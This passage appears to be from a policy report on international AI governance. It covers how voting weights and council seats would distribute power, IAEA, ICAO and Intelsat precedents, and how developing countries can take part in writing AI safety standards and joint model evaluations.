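If a decision needs 80 percent, three coalitions can win: the United States with China (90 percent), the United States with the other states (85 percent), and all three blocs together. The United States is critical in all three. China and the other states are each critical only as the sole partner of the United States, because either could leave the full coalition without changing the result. The United States therefore has three of the five critical cases, an index of 60 percent, while China and the other states have one each, or 20 percent.

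If a decision requires majorities of both compute and population, the United States is needed for the compute majority and the other states are needed for the population majority, so they have 50 percent of the influence each. China has no influence, even though it has more compute than the other states and four times the population of the United States.

| A decision needs | United States | China | All other states |
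|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At least 80 percent of compute | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| At least 90 percent of compute | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| At least 95 percent of compute | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| More than half of population | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| More than half of compute and of population | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The same, with the other states split into two equal blocs | 40% | 20% | 40% (20% for each bloc) |

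Small changes in the voting threshold can greatly shift power, even when each state's share of compute stays the same. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 percent of compute would take all power away from 191 UN members, and raising it to 95 percent would give them a veto. Negotiators who argue only about the weights may miss these effects.

The last row of the table drops the least realistic assumption, that 191 governments vote as one. If they split into two equal blocs, neither bloc has enough people to form a majority with only the United States. The United States would need any two of China and the two blocs, so China's power rises from zero to 20 percent. China would then have good reason to encourage disagreement among the 191 states, and they would have as much reason to settle their differences before the vote.

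The index is also limited because it treats every coalition as equally likely, ignores abstentions, and leaves out the threats and favors that change votes. Counting chips by owner instead of by location would also change the compute shares.

Weighting votes by compute would also be an odd choice for a safety institution, since a country could gain votes by building more of what the institution is supposed to control. It would also leave some regions with almost no votes. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. At the first Global Dialogue, Mohamed al-Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, said that the continent has fewer than 2 percent of the world's data centers, Cyprus Mail reported.

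### Reserved seats on the nuclear and aviation councils

Most big organizations leave regular decisions to a council, so a council seat can give a state more influence than a vote in the full assembly. The IAEA Board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members as the most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. It fills half of these seats each year, and in September 2025 it elected Niger, Togo and nine other countries, according to IAEA (2025).

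Governments argued about this formula before the agency existed. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board controlled by the industrial powers would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seventy years of the dispute through the agency's archives.

African governments lost early contests for seats on the Board. Some negotiators believed they had informally agreed that one of the three elected seats not tied to a region would go to Africa and the Middle East, then a single region. Morocco stood for that seat in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment guaranteeing the region three elected seats, but the amendment did not take effect until 1963, and the same session elected no African state. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called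 "second-class membership". A developing country negotiating over an AI council should therefore have any promise of seats written into the treaty itself.

Leading states gained seats more easily. From 1977 onward, governments argued every year about giving Africa, the Middle East and South Asia more elected seats. China joined the agency in 1984, and the Board agreed to add a designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion".

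In 1999 the General Conference finally approved an amendment expanding the Board from 35 to 43 members, but it still isn't in force. Two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and as the agency has grown, the number required has risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025. At one a year, the remaining 52 would take until about 2077, even if no more states joined. The Board's share of the membership has halved, from 23 of 60 states in 1957 to 35 of about 180.

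The amendment also requires 90 percent of members voting to confirm a list that assigns every member to a region. Members have not agreed on a list, partly because Arab states objected to having Israel in their group. Twelve states belong to no group and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to join one. It was admitted to the Far East group after announcing in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines, whose turn it was to stand. The founders of an AI institution could avoid this problem fairly easily by assigning every state to a group on the first day.

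Deciding which states count as advanced in AI would be harder. In 1988 an IAEA working group considered six ways to apportion seats: by the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of nuclear raw materials, and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. A later group of experts mostly agreed on which criteria should count but not on how to weigh them. For AI, the criteria could include compute, notable models, researchers, users and population, and each government would presumably prefer the one on which it ranks highest.

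ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, also reserves places for leading states but lets all its members choose who gets them. According to ICAO, the September 2025 election filled 36 Council seats in three groups:

- ten for states of chief importance in air transport, including Brazil, China and the United States
- twelve for the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, including India, Nigeria and Singapore
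- fourteen to represent the world's regions, including Belize, Mali and Malaysia.

ICAO has also been better than the IAEA at adding seats. According to ICAO, its Council began with 21 seats and grew in four steps to 36 by 1990. Governments agreed in 2016 to expand it to 40, and ICAO announced that Ecuador's ratification in June 2026 completed the 128 required. That took ten years, but the number of ratifications required was fixed, whereas the number the IAEA requires rises with each new member.

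The Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November 2026. Each state present had one vote, and a candidate needed a majority of those voting, according to Radio Generation's *AU congratulates Ethiopia on its election to the Global Aviation Council* (2026). Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Africa now has nine of the 40 seats, or 22.5 percent, not far below its 28 percent share of UN members.

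Russia's position shows how the method of selection matters. In June 2026 the IAEA Board designated Russia for another year. The European Union called this unacceptable because of the war in Ukraine but acknowledged that the decision followed the Statute, according to its diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). Russia lost its ICAO seat in the 2022 election and did not stand in November 2026. Ukraine's government attributed this to pressure from Kyiv, Washington and European capitals, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

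For an AI safety institution, designating the top few members, as the IAEA does, is probably safer than electing them. If every seat were elected, members could punish a leading AI state by voting it off the council. The state might deserve it, but the institution would then have less contact with the laboratories it most needed to inspect. Designation can also entrench the same members. Iran complained in 2015 of "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", and it was right on this point, because the sitting Board picks the designated members. An AI treaty could have an outside body measure technical standing every few years, and could limit designated members to a minority of the council.

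### Intelsat and the AI proposals modeled on it

The most detailed voting scheme for an AI institution borrows from Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat worked. Forethought researches the transition to very advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

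Intelsat allocated votes by expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometers, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes. As new members joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers together could never have more than 17 percent, and the US share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

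Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least one European partner. If 60 days passed without agreement on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, the exact share held by Canada, Australia and Japan. European governments could therefore delay these decisions but could not block them permanently.

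The founders had agreed in 1964 to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. The agreements also gave every member state one vote in a new Assembly, while a Board of Governors with seats based on shares handled daily management. The allies had accepted poor terms at first in return for a set date to renegotiate, and they did well in the renegotiation. An AI institution might not develop the same way, because everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that the United States would be less willing to promise a renegotiation if it expected its lead in AI to grow.

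A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), applies the model to a joint project that would build AGI. Its members would ban frontier training runs anywhere else. Votes would follow equity, which the project would divide like this:

- 52 percent for the United States
- 15 percent for eight other founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea
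- 10 percent for all countries that keep to the project's rules, half of it in equal portions and half by population
- 23 percent for sale to other countries and to companies, although companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Together, the nine founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass any decision without votes from other countries.

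The United States could reach two thirds of the vote by itself if companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only equity that carries votes. It would then have 52 parts out of 77, or 67.5 percent. Only the requirement for the founders' agreement would restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement. This may be an oversight in what Forethought calls a work in progress, but any government offered the text should insist on restoring the requirement.

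Countries outside the founding group would mostly get money rather than influence. If every UN member kept to the rules, Barbados would receive about 0.026 percent of the equity for free and India about 0.9 percent. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would get seats on the governing board, so neither country would have a seat unless it bought a larger share. Forethought concedes that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country controlling AGI.

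The physical safeguards in the plan may matter more than the votes. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. Even New Zealand, with a tiny share of the votes, would have this power. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock one.

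The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium is more inclusive but less detailed about who would decide. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that alone could train AI above a set amount of computation. All countries could join, and the laboratory would share the benefits fairly among them. The paper sets no voting rule or formula for seats.

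This is a serious omission because the most important power in the plan is setting the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower it over time, as better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous. Each reduction would make more of the members' own projects illegal. A country with a small national AI program would want to know, before signing, whether it could vote on these reductions. The plan also seeks broad participation in the ban but restricts participation in the most advanced research for security reasons, so most members would have to judge the laboratory's safety from what it chose to tell them.

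### Why leading states might refuse equal votes

The United States has rejected equal voting on a new technology before. It passed its satellite law in August 1962, and within a month it had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks that led to Intelsat. It expected them to favor one nation, one vote, and it feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delays.

Its objections would be stronger for AI. The 129 smallest members of the UN, enough for a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, have less than a tenth of the world's people and hardly any of its advanced AI. With equal votes, they could set limits on companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and on systems that the US and Chinese armed forces consider essential. Neither government would readily let others set those limits. Both could also keep building AI outside the institution,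 which gives them strong bargaining power over its rules.

Large developing countries also have some reason to dislike a rule of one vote per state. India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have the same voting power as Tuvalu, with about 10,000.

The case for equal votes is that advanced AI could harm every country, including those that earn nothing from it. If voting power is proportional to compute, the states that the institution is meant to restrain also control it. A bank regulator would have the same problem if banks held votes in proportion to their deposits.

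A double majority deals with much of this. Decisions could require one majority counted by states and another weighted by compute or money paid in, with thresholds low enough that no single country could block everything. A United States veto is hard to avoid if votes are weighted by compute, because compute is now so concentrated that any majority of it needs the United States. Capping each country's weight, as Intelsat did at 40 percent, would help. With that cap and a simple majority on the weighted count, other members could in principle outvote the United States. It might refuse those terms today, which is a reason to ask for a fixed date for renegotiation, as the Europeans did in 1964.

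Governments could also use different rules for different decisions. Giving every state an equal vote would do little harm to the leading states on questions such as which languages to test models in or how to spend a training budget. Halting a training run on a leading state's territory would need that state's consent, whatever the treaty's voting rules.

### Influence without votes, and votes without influence

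Most decisions at Intelsat were unanimous, despite its elaborate voting rules. Members presumably worked out who would win a vote and settled beforehand. Voting rules still matter in such a system because they determine whose consent the others need, but a government has to take part in the negotiations before the vote to influence the outcome.

Using a vote well is also much harder than obtaining one. To oppose a safety rule effectively, a delegate needs to understand the rule, propose something better and persuade others over several months. A large ministry can assign ten people to that work, while the delegate from a small one may be covering trade and fisheries in the same week. Dependence on a foreign AI supplier may also sway a country's vote, whatever its own experts advise.

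Some states have influence beyond their seats and votes. The Netherlands could ask for favorable terms in return for continuing to supply ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has leverage through its chip factories even though it has no UN seat. In Forethought's plan, one way allies could persuade the United States to share control is by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment. Few developing countries can make such a threat, but they could still gain by negotiating together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat when they couldn't build a rival system.

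Access to working meetings is easier to grant than a seat. The only concrete result of the IAEA's 1988 review of its Board was a decision to open two committees, on technical assistance and on the budget, to members without a Board seat. According to Mayhew, the Board could do this on its own authority, without an amendment or ratification. An AI safety institution could do the same from the start by letting every member attend its technical committees, read the test results and question the inspectors. For Barbados, this access and the money to pay one good engineer might be worth more than a turn on the council every fifteen years.

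## How safety standards are written, and what keeps developing countries from shaping them

Specialists outside the UN write most international AI safety standards (agreed requirements or test methods for judging whether a system is safe enough). A joint committee of the standards organizations ISO and IEC publishes formal standards, and a network of government AI safety institutes works out how to test the most capable models. An engineer with access to a technical committee can improve a safety rule only while its drafters are still willing to change it, but most developing countries have too few people to follow the joint committee's drafting. Kenya is the only developing country among the network's ten members.

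### From a proposal to a published standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. They set up their joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO. A country can join as a participating member, which votes and should send experts, or as an observing member, which can read the drafts and comment.

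Suppose Kenya's standards body wants a standard for testing whether a chatbot's safeguards hold in several languages. Its proposal would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What Kenya needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on an outline, and at least five must name experts for the project | Allies willing to lend experts |
| Drafting | A working group of those experts writes the text in English | A specialist with time for frequent meetings |
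| Committee draft | Members send comments, and the working group decides how to answer each one | A national committee that can propose exact wording |
| Enquiry | All ISO and IEC members have about 12 weeks to vote and comment | The same committee, and support from other countries |
| Final vote | If the enquiry led to technical changes, members vote on the finished text | Votes, since it is too late to redraft |

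The text passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The whole process usually takes around three years. The standard is voluntary unless a government or customer requires it.

Kenya would have the most influence during drafting. A working group is small, its members sit as individual experts, and someone who proposes a good paragraph can often get it adopted. By the enquiry stage, a government that dislikes the basic approach can vote no, but many others would have to do the same to stop the text.

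Much of the work also happens before the first stage. NIST, the US standards agency, is organizing a group to write "zero drafts", which are made as complete as possible before they enter the formal process. One of them covers testing AI systems. Members can also fast-track an existing standard straight to the enquiry vote. Committees like having a draft to work from, but a country that joins when the project officially begins may find that the important choices are already in the text.

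Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can become part of a standard the same way. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, says two standards in the committee's series on AI testing recently reached the publication stage and refer to its work. A national delegate who objected to how MLCommons defined a harmful answer would have done better to raise the objection with MLCommons a year or two earlier.

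### How the safety institutes agree on test methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the World Bank's income groups, Kenya is lower-middle-income and the other eight countries are high-income, as is the European Union as a whole. China and India are not members.

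In February 2026 the network published eight points its members had agreed on, summarized in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most concern good scientific practice, such as setting a clear objective before a test and reporting enough detail for others to repeat it. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

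According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network then completed its first guidance document, and its members met in Seoul that summer. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, get the best performance from a model, and log and debug their tests. The French institute added that evaluators with little money should first identify the decision the test will inform, and start with a light test that shows whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This advice may be more useful to a ministry in a poor country than anything in the main document.

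The guidance builds on a NIST publication because the US institute, which is part of NIST, worked to shape it. The institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote afterwards that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's efforts, including its draft practices for automated benchmark tests, and that the institute would keep advocating "for U.S. interests". Every other member is free to do the same, and the US draft may well have been the best text available. But a government needs its own draft, or at least detailed amendments, to compete with another country's draft.

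The institutes have also published three joint tests, in which members try out methods on real models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each institute did.

| Joint test | Who led it | Who else ran models | Kenya's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Not recorded | Not recorded, though the pilot reported results in Swahili and Yoruba |
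| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore | Australia, Japan | Judged and analyzed answers in Kiswahili (the Swahili language) |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Australia, European Union, France, South Korea | Built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translated; judged answers |

Kenya's role grew from checking answers to designing tasks, and Kenyan staff co-authored the last two reports. But the lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. Four other institutes helped substantially to design the agent test, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running a model.

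Being able to run the model matters because testing is mostly trial and error. A Kenyan reviewer who suspects that a slightly reworded request would get past a model's safeguards can try it in a minute if the model is on her own system. Otherwise, she has to ask someone in Singapore to run the test for her.

Adan and colleagues call this a control gap. Their evidence is good, but it doesn't show that anyone pushed Kenya aside. They worked from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Canada, a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, also has no record of running models in any of the three tests. The two countries may have agreed to a division of labor, although Canada could more easily have chosen a different one.

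### Where developing countries drop out

Low-income countries take part in 7 percent of ISO's active technical committees and high-income countries in 84 percent, according to World Bank figures repeated in the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative's *What the World Bank Says About Standards, and Why Inclusive Participation Matters*. The AI committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members in September 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), and 48 participating members in 2025, according to the ITU. But these totals don't distinguish members that only vote from those that send experts to draft standards.

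Developing countries' participation looks far better if the count includes statements of principle. Okolo and Raji discuss the OECD's and UNESCO's AI principles under the heading of standards bodies, and UNESCO's 194 member states include almost every developing country. But a diplomat can agree within a few days that AI should be fair and transparent, while agreeing on how many wrong answers make a model unsafe requires someone who has run the test.

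Membership fees are probably the smallest obstacle, because ISO scales them to the size of a country's economy and trade. Under ISO/IEC rules, the total cost of a standard also includes travel and experts' time, which aren't much cheaper for a poor country. If a specialist earning $40,000 a year spends one day a week on a single draft and makes two $4,000 trips a year, the work costs $16,000 a year, or $48,000 over three years. The AI committee had 35 standards in progress in September 2024. Following them all at that pace would take seven full-time specialists, and a small country may not have that many people with the right training in its whole government.

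The rules also call for committees to allow remote participation where they can. This saves the airfare, but the specialist still loses a day of other work, and a meeting at a convenient hour for Washington and Berlin falls in the middle of the night in Fiji. Drafting in English is another obstacle. A delegate from Senegal or Laos has to argue over the difference between "should" and "shall" in a second or third language, and then explain it at home to people who may not read English.

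Lack of expertise is a problem for rich countries too. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* observes that the committee's members are mostly general standards organizations without deep technical knowledge of AI, and that safety institutes had largely stayed out of its work. A rich country can fix this by sending someone from its safety institute or a large company, but most developing countries have neither.

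Access to models is harder to get. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them, and none had documented access to a proprietary model before its release or to its inner workings. Their results therefore came too late to affect decisions about releasing those models. Several projects relied on free credits from AI companies or cloud providers, and one, IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources. This arrangement limits researchers even when nobody threatens them, because credits run out and researchers must apply again to test the next model.

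The African projects that controlled both their test design and their computing did best. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, which a foundation paid for. A South African team working on sentiment in local languages had no outside funding and used university machines and some rented cloud time. These tests were narrow and much simpler than checking whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack, but they show that a good evaluation can be cheap, and that a shortage of chips is sometimes less of an obstacle than a shortage of permanent jobs for the people who use them.

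A country can take part in preparing for a summit and still be missing from the summit itself. Nalwoga notes in *India AI Impact Summit* that Africans took part in the working groups before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, but that the summit showed a stark gap in African representation.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) helps explain why countries drop out of standard-setting at different points. The paper, from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries by what they can do and what they want from AI policy. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can propose their own rules. The countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, balance outside rules against each other. Most African Union members put development first, and Pacific and Caribbean islands mostly rely on templates from regional organizations or UNESCO. Paying for travel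 to a drafting meeting would therefore help an ASEAN country with specialists available, but would do little for an island that has nobody to send.

Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion depends less on seats than on the ability to evaluate models, build datasets and use computing power. This is mostly right, but a country that has these abilities and no seat can find fault with a standard without being able to change it. The conclusion also suits a country that offers capacity building and would rather not reopen the question of who makes the rules.

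China came late to standard-setting but is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and has multiplied its leadership posts at least fivefold over roughly two decades, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition*. Very few developing countries have an industrial policy, or an industry, that could support the same effort.

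### What changes when more countries take part

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example, the joint test of languages. The institutes started with 699 English prompts, 400 of them from MLCommons. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Institutes translated some or all of the prompts into nine other languages and gave them to two open-weight models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments.

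Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Across all languages, people judged 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. But in Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a category of harm, and at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. A Kenyan regulator choosing between the models from English scores alone would not have seen these Kiswahili results.

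Human reviewers also found mistakes in the automated judging. Sometimes a model began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, in languages including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin. The automated judge often passed these answers because of the warning. In one case, someone asked about a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The judge passed an answer that listed the practical requirements and advised consulting a lawyer, but the human reviewer thought the answer helped with the request.

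Automated judges disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, on 19 percent of answers. Telugu was next at 15 percent, while Kiswahili was under 5 percent. Automated judges can therefore fail badly even in the language of a rich country with excellent engineers. In the later test of AI agents, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. India had no institute in the network to work on Telugu or Hindi.

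A safety test can be translated perfectly and still give wrong results because laws differ between countries. Canada's reviewers, checking the Cantonese version, noticed that one prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, although the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Refusing that request would have counted as safe behavior when it was merely unhelpful. A developing country's laws on privacy, land or political speech could cause the same problem repeatedly, and only someone who knew those laws would notice.

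Kenya's work on the agent test changed what the institutes looked for. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the test, which checked in nine languages whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity risks. The Kenyan team's tasks added local forms of fraud and impersonation. Another country would have had less reason to think of these, though it might have done so eventually.

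Vij and colleagues tested most languages only once, with few reviewers, on models from 2024 that are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages aren't a sound basis for rating current products. The lessons about method remain more useful. They also plausibly influenced the members' agreement on languages and cultures in February 2026, which came after two joint tests had shown the problem, though the members didn't say so explicitly.

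Without this kind of input, countries end up adopting standards that others wrote for different conditions. *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, warns that this can lock a country into particular technology and narrow its policy choices. Okolo and Raji want working groups on how standards would operate where internet connections are poor or attitudes to privacy differ. For example, a safety rule that assumes a constant connection to a monitoring service would fail in a rural clinic that is offline half the day.

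### Paying for delegates

Food safety is the area of standard-setting with the longest record of paying for delegates from poor countries to attend meetings. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, writes international food standards and has almost 190 members. In its early decades, many developing countries were members but rarely attended its meetings. From 2004 to 2015, a trust fund run by the World Health Organization paid for more than 2,000 people to attend them.

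Evaluators credited the Codex fund with raising attendance but found less improvement in what delegates contributed at meetings. The fund's successor, which began in 2016, therefore concentrates on multi-year grants to build national food-standards committees. An AI fund should take this approach from the start, by paying a specialist's salary at home for several years and spending only a little on airfares.

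Attendance alone can matter, however. In July 2012 the Codex Commission voted 69 to 67 to adopt residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. Two or three delegates who missed the meeting could have changed a rule that affected a large part of the world's meat trade. ISO's committees vote by correspondence, so an absent country can still vote on an AI standard, but it would be voting on a text it had not helped write.

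### Sharing delegates, laboratories and drafting jobs

Regional organizations could spread the cost. If the fifteen members of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, shared the seven specialists needed to follow every AI draft, each country would pay for about half a position. Caribbean governments set up a similar joint team for trade negotiations in 1997. The African Union's office for animal resources has brought African experts together before Codex meetings to agree on common positions.

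Only national bodies can vote in ISO, but a regional organization can apply for liaison status, which lets it read documents and send experts to the drafting groups. ISO lists 29 liaison organizations for its AI committee. At least ten are European, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and a European association of medical device makers. The African Union, ASEAN and CARICOM are not on the list. Applying would be a cheap first step for all three, and liaison status would let their experts take part while drafts are easiest to change.

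A single delegation for all developing countries would be less useful. Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's AI strategy emphasizes environmental damage and threats to African values, while ASEAN's guide sorts systems by how much human supervision they need. Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on particular subjects, such as affordable computing or data in local languages, and doubt that a united bloc will form soon. The lack of a bloc is no great loss for standards, since a working group on Kiswahili tests, for example, needs Kenya and Tanzania much more than it needs Brazil.

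Shared testing centers would help developing countries produce test results to bring to standards meetings, which paying for delegates can't do. Okolo and Raji suggest regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. The ITU has begun a program that is far from a working laboratory but has the right members, with ten pilot countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. According to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), participants at a workshop in New Delhi in October 2026 reached a shared understanding of what they would need from an AI "sandbox", a controlled setting for checking fairness, robustness and safety before wider use.

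A center needs more than equipment. Adan and colleagues propose that in every joint test each participant should lead the work on at least one category of harm, including how to score it, and should have direct access to the models. The terms of access should be in writing and last for several years, and participants should be free to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped to build. The network could apply most of these modest conditions to its next test without a treaty or much money. The models in the language test had public weights, so no company's permission was needed.

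The last common proposal is to reserve drafting jobs for developing countries. ISO already has a scheme called twinning, in which an experienced member guides a partner through committee work. ISO's *Guidance on twinning* extends this to leadership, so that a developing country can share the job of running a working group or a secretariat. Sharing that job is valuable because whoever runs the group decides which comments to take up first and which wording goes into the next draft. However, the experienced partner can go on leading indefinitely while the other takes notes. A fixed date for swapping roles would prevent this. Reserving a post would achieve nothing if the country had no specialist to fill it, so funding for a specialist's salary has to come first.

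Long-term salaries and shared testing centers look like the most valuable of these remedies, and they work best together. A specialist with test results can influence a draft from a liaison seat, by email or through a friendly delegation, while a delegate who has a reserved seat but no results mostly has to trust what the others say.

### Whether wider participation would slow urgent work

A formal AI standard already takes about three years, and every new member brings comments that the drafters must answer. A serious objection to adding members is that if an AI agent is likely to attack banks next spring, waiting for 48 countries to agree on terminology would be irresponsible. Ho and colleagues argue similarly for letting a small group of capable states deal with urgent risks first.

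The available evidence doesn't suggest that poor countries are the main cause of delay. Singapore led the language test in February 2025 with eight other participants, including Kenya, and a full report was out by June. The ISO/IEC committee gained nine participating members in about a year and its list of standards kept growing, though this is weak evidence because some of the new members may hardly take part. At Codex, the residue limits for ractopamine were stuck for years because the United States wanted them and the European Union and China did not.

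Leaving countries out can cause delays later. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that if developing countries have to fight for a voice, they will become suspicious and may not support the result. The World Bank likewise argues that standards spread more widely when developing countries have helped to write them. If ten institutes finish a safety test in four months but 150 governments ignore it for five years, finishing it quickly has not saved time. However, a test aimed at a handful of AI companies can take effect as soon as those companies and their governments accept it, even if no one else does.

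Who should write a standard depends on what it is for. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen should come from the few people with the expertise to write it, and they should keep parts of it secret. Reviewers from thirty countries would add delay and a risk of leaks. But on fraud, medical advice and safeguards in other languages, the countries now left out know things that the experts in London and Washington don't, and a test written without them is likely to be wrong.

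ISO also has a quicker type of document for urgent cases, the publicly available specification. A simple majority of a committee's participating members can approve one, and it lasts at most six years unless the committee turns it into a full standard. A small group of institutes could write an urgent test in a few weeks and publish it this way. Other countries would get a fixed period, perhaps a year, to try the test in their own languages and send back results, after which the drafters would have to revise it or let it lapse. The expiry date matters because committees rarely choose to reopen a text that already suits the people who wrote it.

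## How safety rules reach states that did not agree to them

A safety rule that ten governments agree on does not bind the other 183 members of the UN. International law protects a state from most rules it has not accepted, and only the Security Council can override that protection quickly. The law gives much less protection against economic pressure, so a country that has not agreed to a rule can still lose customers, chip supplies or access to a model, often without a hearing.

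### What a treaty can do to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state agrees. Under Article 35, such a state takes on a duty only if the parties intended to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can give rights to outside states much more easily than it can impose duties on them. If the parties intend to give an outside state a right, that state is presumed under Article 36 to accept it until there is some sign that it doesn't. Members of an AI institution could therefore promise every country a warning about serious incidents, or a hearing before a trade ban, and a non-member could rely on that promise without signing anything. Under Article 37, the members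 cannot later withdraw the right without the non-member's consent if they meant it to be irrevocable.

The consent requirement gives states only limited protection against unwanted duties, because governments can be pressured into consenting. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force. Developing countries at the conference that drafted it wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but settled for a separate declaration condemning it. So if a state joins an AI treaty only because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips, its consent is probably valid.

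Under Article 38, a treaty's rule can come to bind states outside the treaty as custom if most states follow it because they believe the law requires it. States that objected consistently from the start are exempt. This is unlikely to happen soon with AI testing, since so few governments do any. An older customary rule may be more useful to small states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held, in a case about mines off the Albanian coast, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. If the United States government knew that an AI agent in Virginia was attacking banks in Barbados and did nothing, Barbados could argue that the United States had broken this rule, even without an AI treaty. Finding a court to hear the case would be harder, because neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction.

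Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the organization to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as necessary for peace and security. Nearly every state is now a member, so the provision matters little, and lawyers disagree about whether it binds non-members at all.

### The Security Council as lawmaker

Every state that joins the UN agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions. On 28 April 2004 the Council used this power to pass something close to a world law. All 15 Council members voted in favor (UN Security Council, 2004), and the other 176 UN members at the time had no vote.

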